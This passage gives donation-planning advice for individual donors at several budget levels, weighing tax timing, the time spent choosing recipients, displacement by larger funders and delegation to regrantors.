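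If the report is late, the main drawback of waiting for it is that the gift may fall in the next tax year. A donor with an income of $80,000 who takes the standard deduction saves $220 on a $1,000 cash gift. If they move this year's gift to January and also give in December 2027, they can deduct only $1,000 across the two gifts, so they lose that $220. Gifts to donor-advised funds don't qualify for this deduction, so a donor who uses an online giving platform should check that its receipt qualifies.

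A donor who gives $1,000 to a fund is assuming that its managers know of better uses for the money than the donor does. Someone who knows a capable researcher who can't afford a $900 trip to a workshop should probably pay for the trip, even though the gift is usually not deductible.

With $10,000, the donor spends two hours choosing three candidates from Mowshowitz's list, Dickens's posts and the profiles on grantmaking.ai, looking for groups that need less than $250,000. They then spend four hours on each, working through the five questions above, and give everything to the best one. This takes twelve more hours than giving to the pooled fund. That time is worth $600, so the chosen group has to do at least 6% more good per dollar than the fund to justify the effort.

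The plan depends on other funders not filling the gap. Suppose the donor's chosen grant does 20% more good per dollar than the pooled fund's grants, and any money it displaces does 80% as much good as those grants. If the chance of displacement is *f*, each dollar is worth 1.2 × (1 − *f*) + 0.8 × *f*, which falls below the required 1.06 once *f* is above 35%. A donor who learns that a large funder is about to decide on the same request should therefore wait for the decision or use the pooled fund. The donor could also save tax by giving $30,000 every third year, but the group has to know in advance that it will then receive nothing for two years.

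With $50,000, the donor can follow organisations from year to year. They give $30,000 to a small group with a good record and tell it to expect about the same next year unless something goes badly wrong. This follows Mowshowitz's advice to relieve good people of constant fundraising. They give another $10,000 to a new project found through their own work or a funding circle. They spend about a quarter of the 60 hours checking what happened to last year's recipients.

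Delegating would cost about the same, since Manifund's suggested contribution would be $2,500 and the donor's 60 hours are worth $3,000. The decision therefore depends on whether the donor chooses better than a regrantor would. The yearly check gives some evidence of this. If large funders fully support every group the donor picks within a few months of the donation, as happened with some projects that the regrantor Joel Becker considered and passed over, the donor is probably not finding anything that others would miss. After two such years, the donor could let a regrantor choose and save most of the 60 hours.

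The last $10,000 stays in a savings account for urgent requests, such as two months' salary for a team between grants or $7,000 for a candidate on the day a campaign opens. If nothing suitable turns up by the following December, the money goes to the pooled fund.
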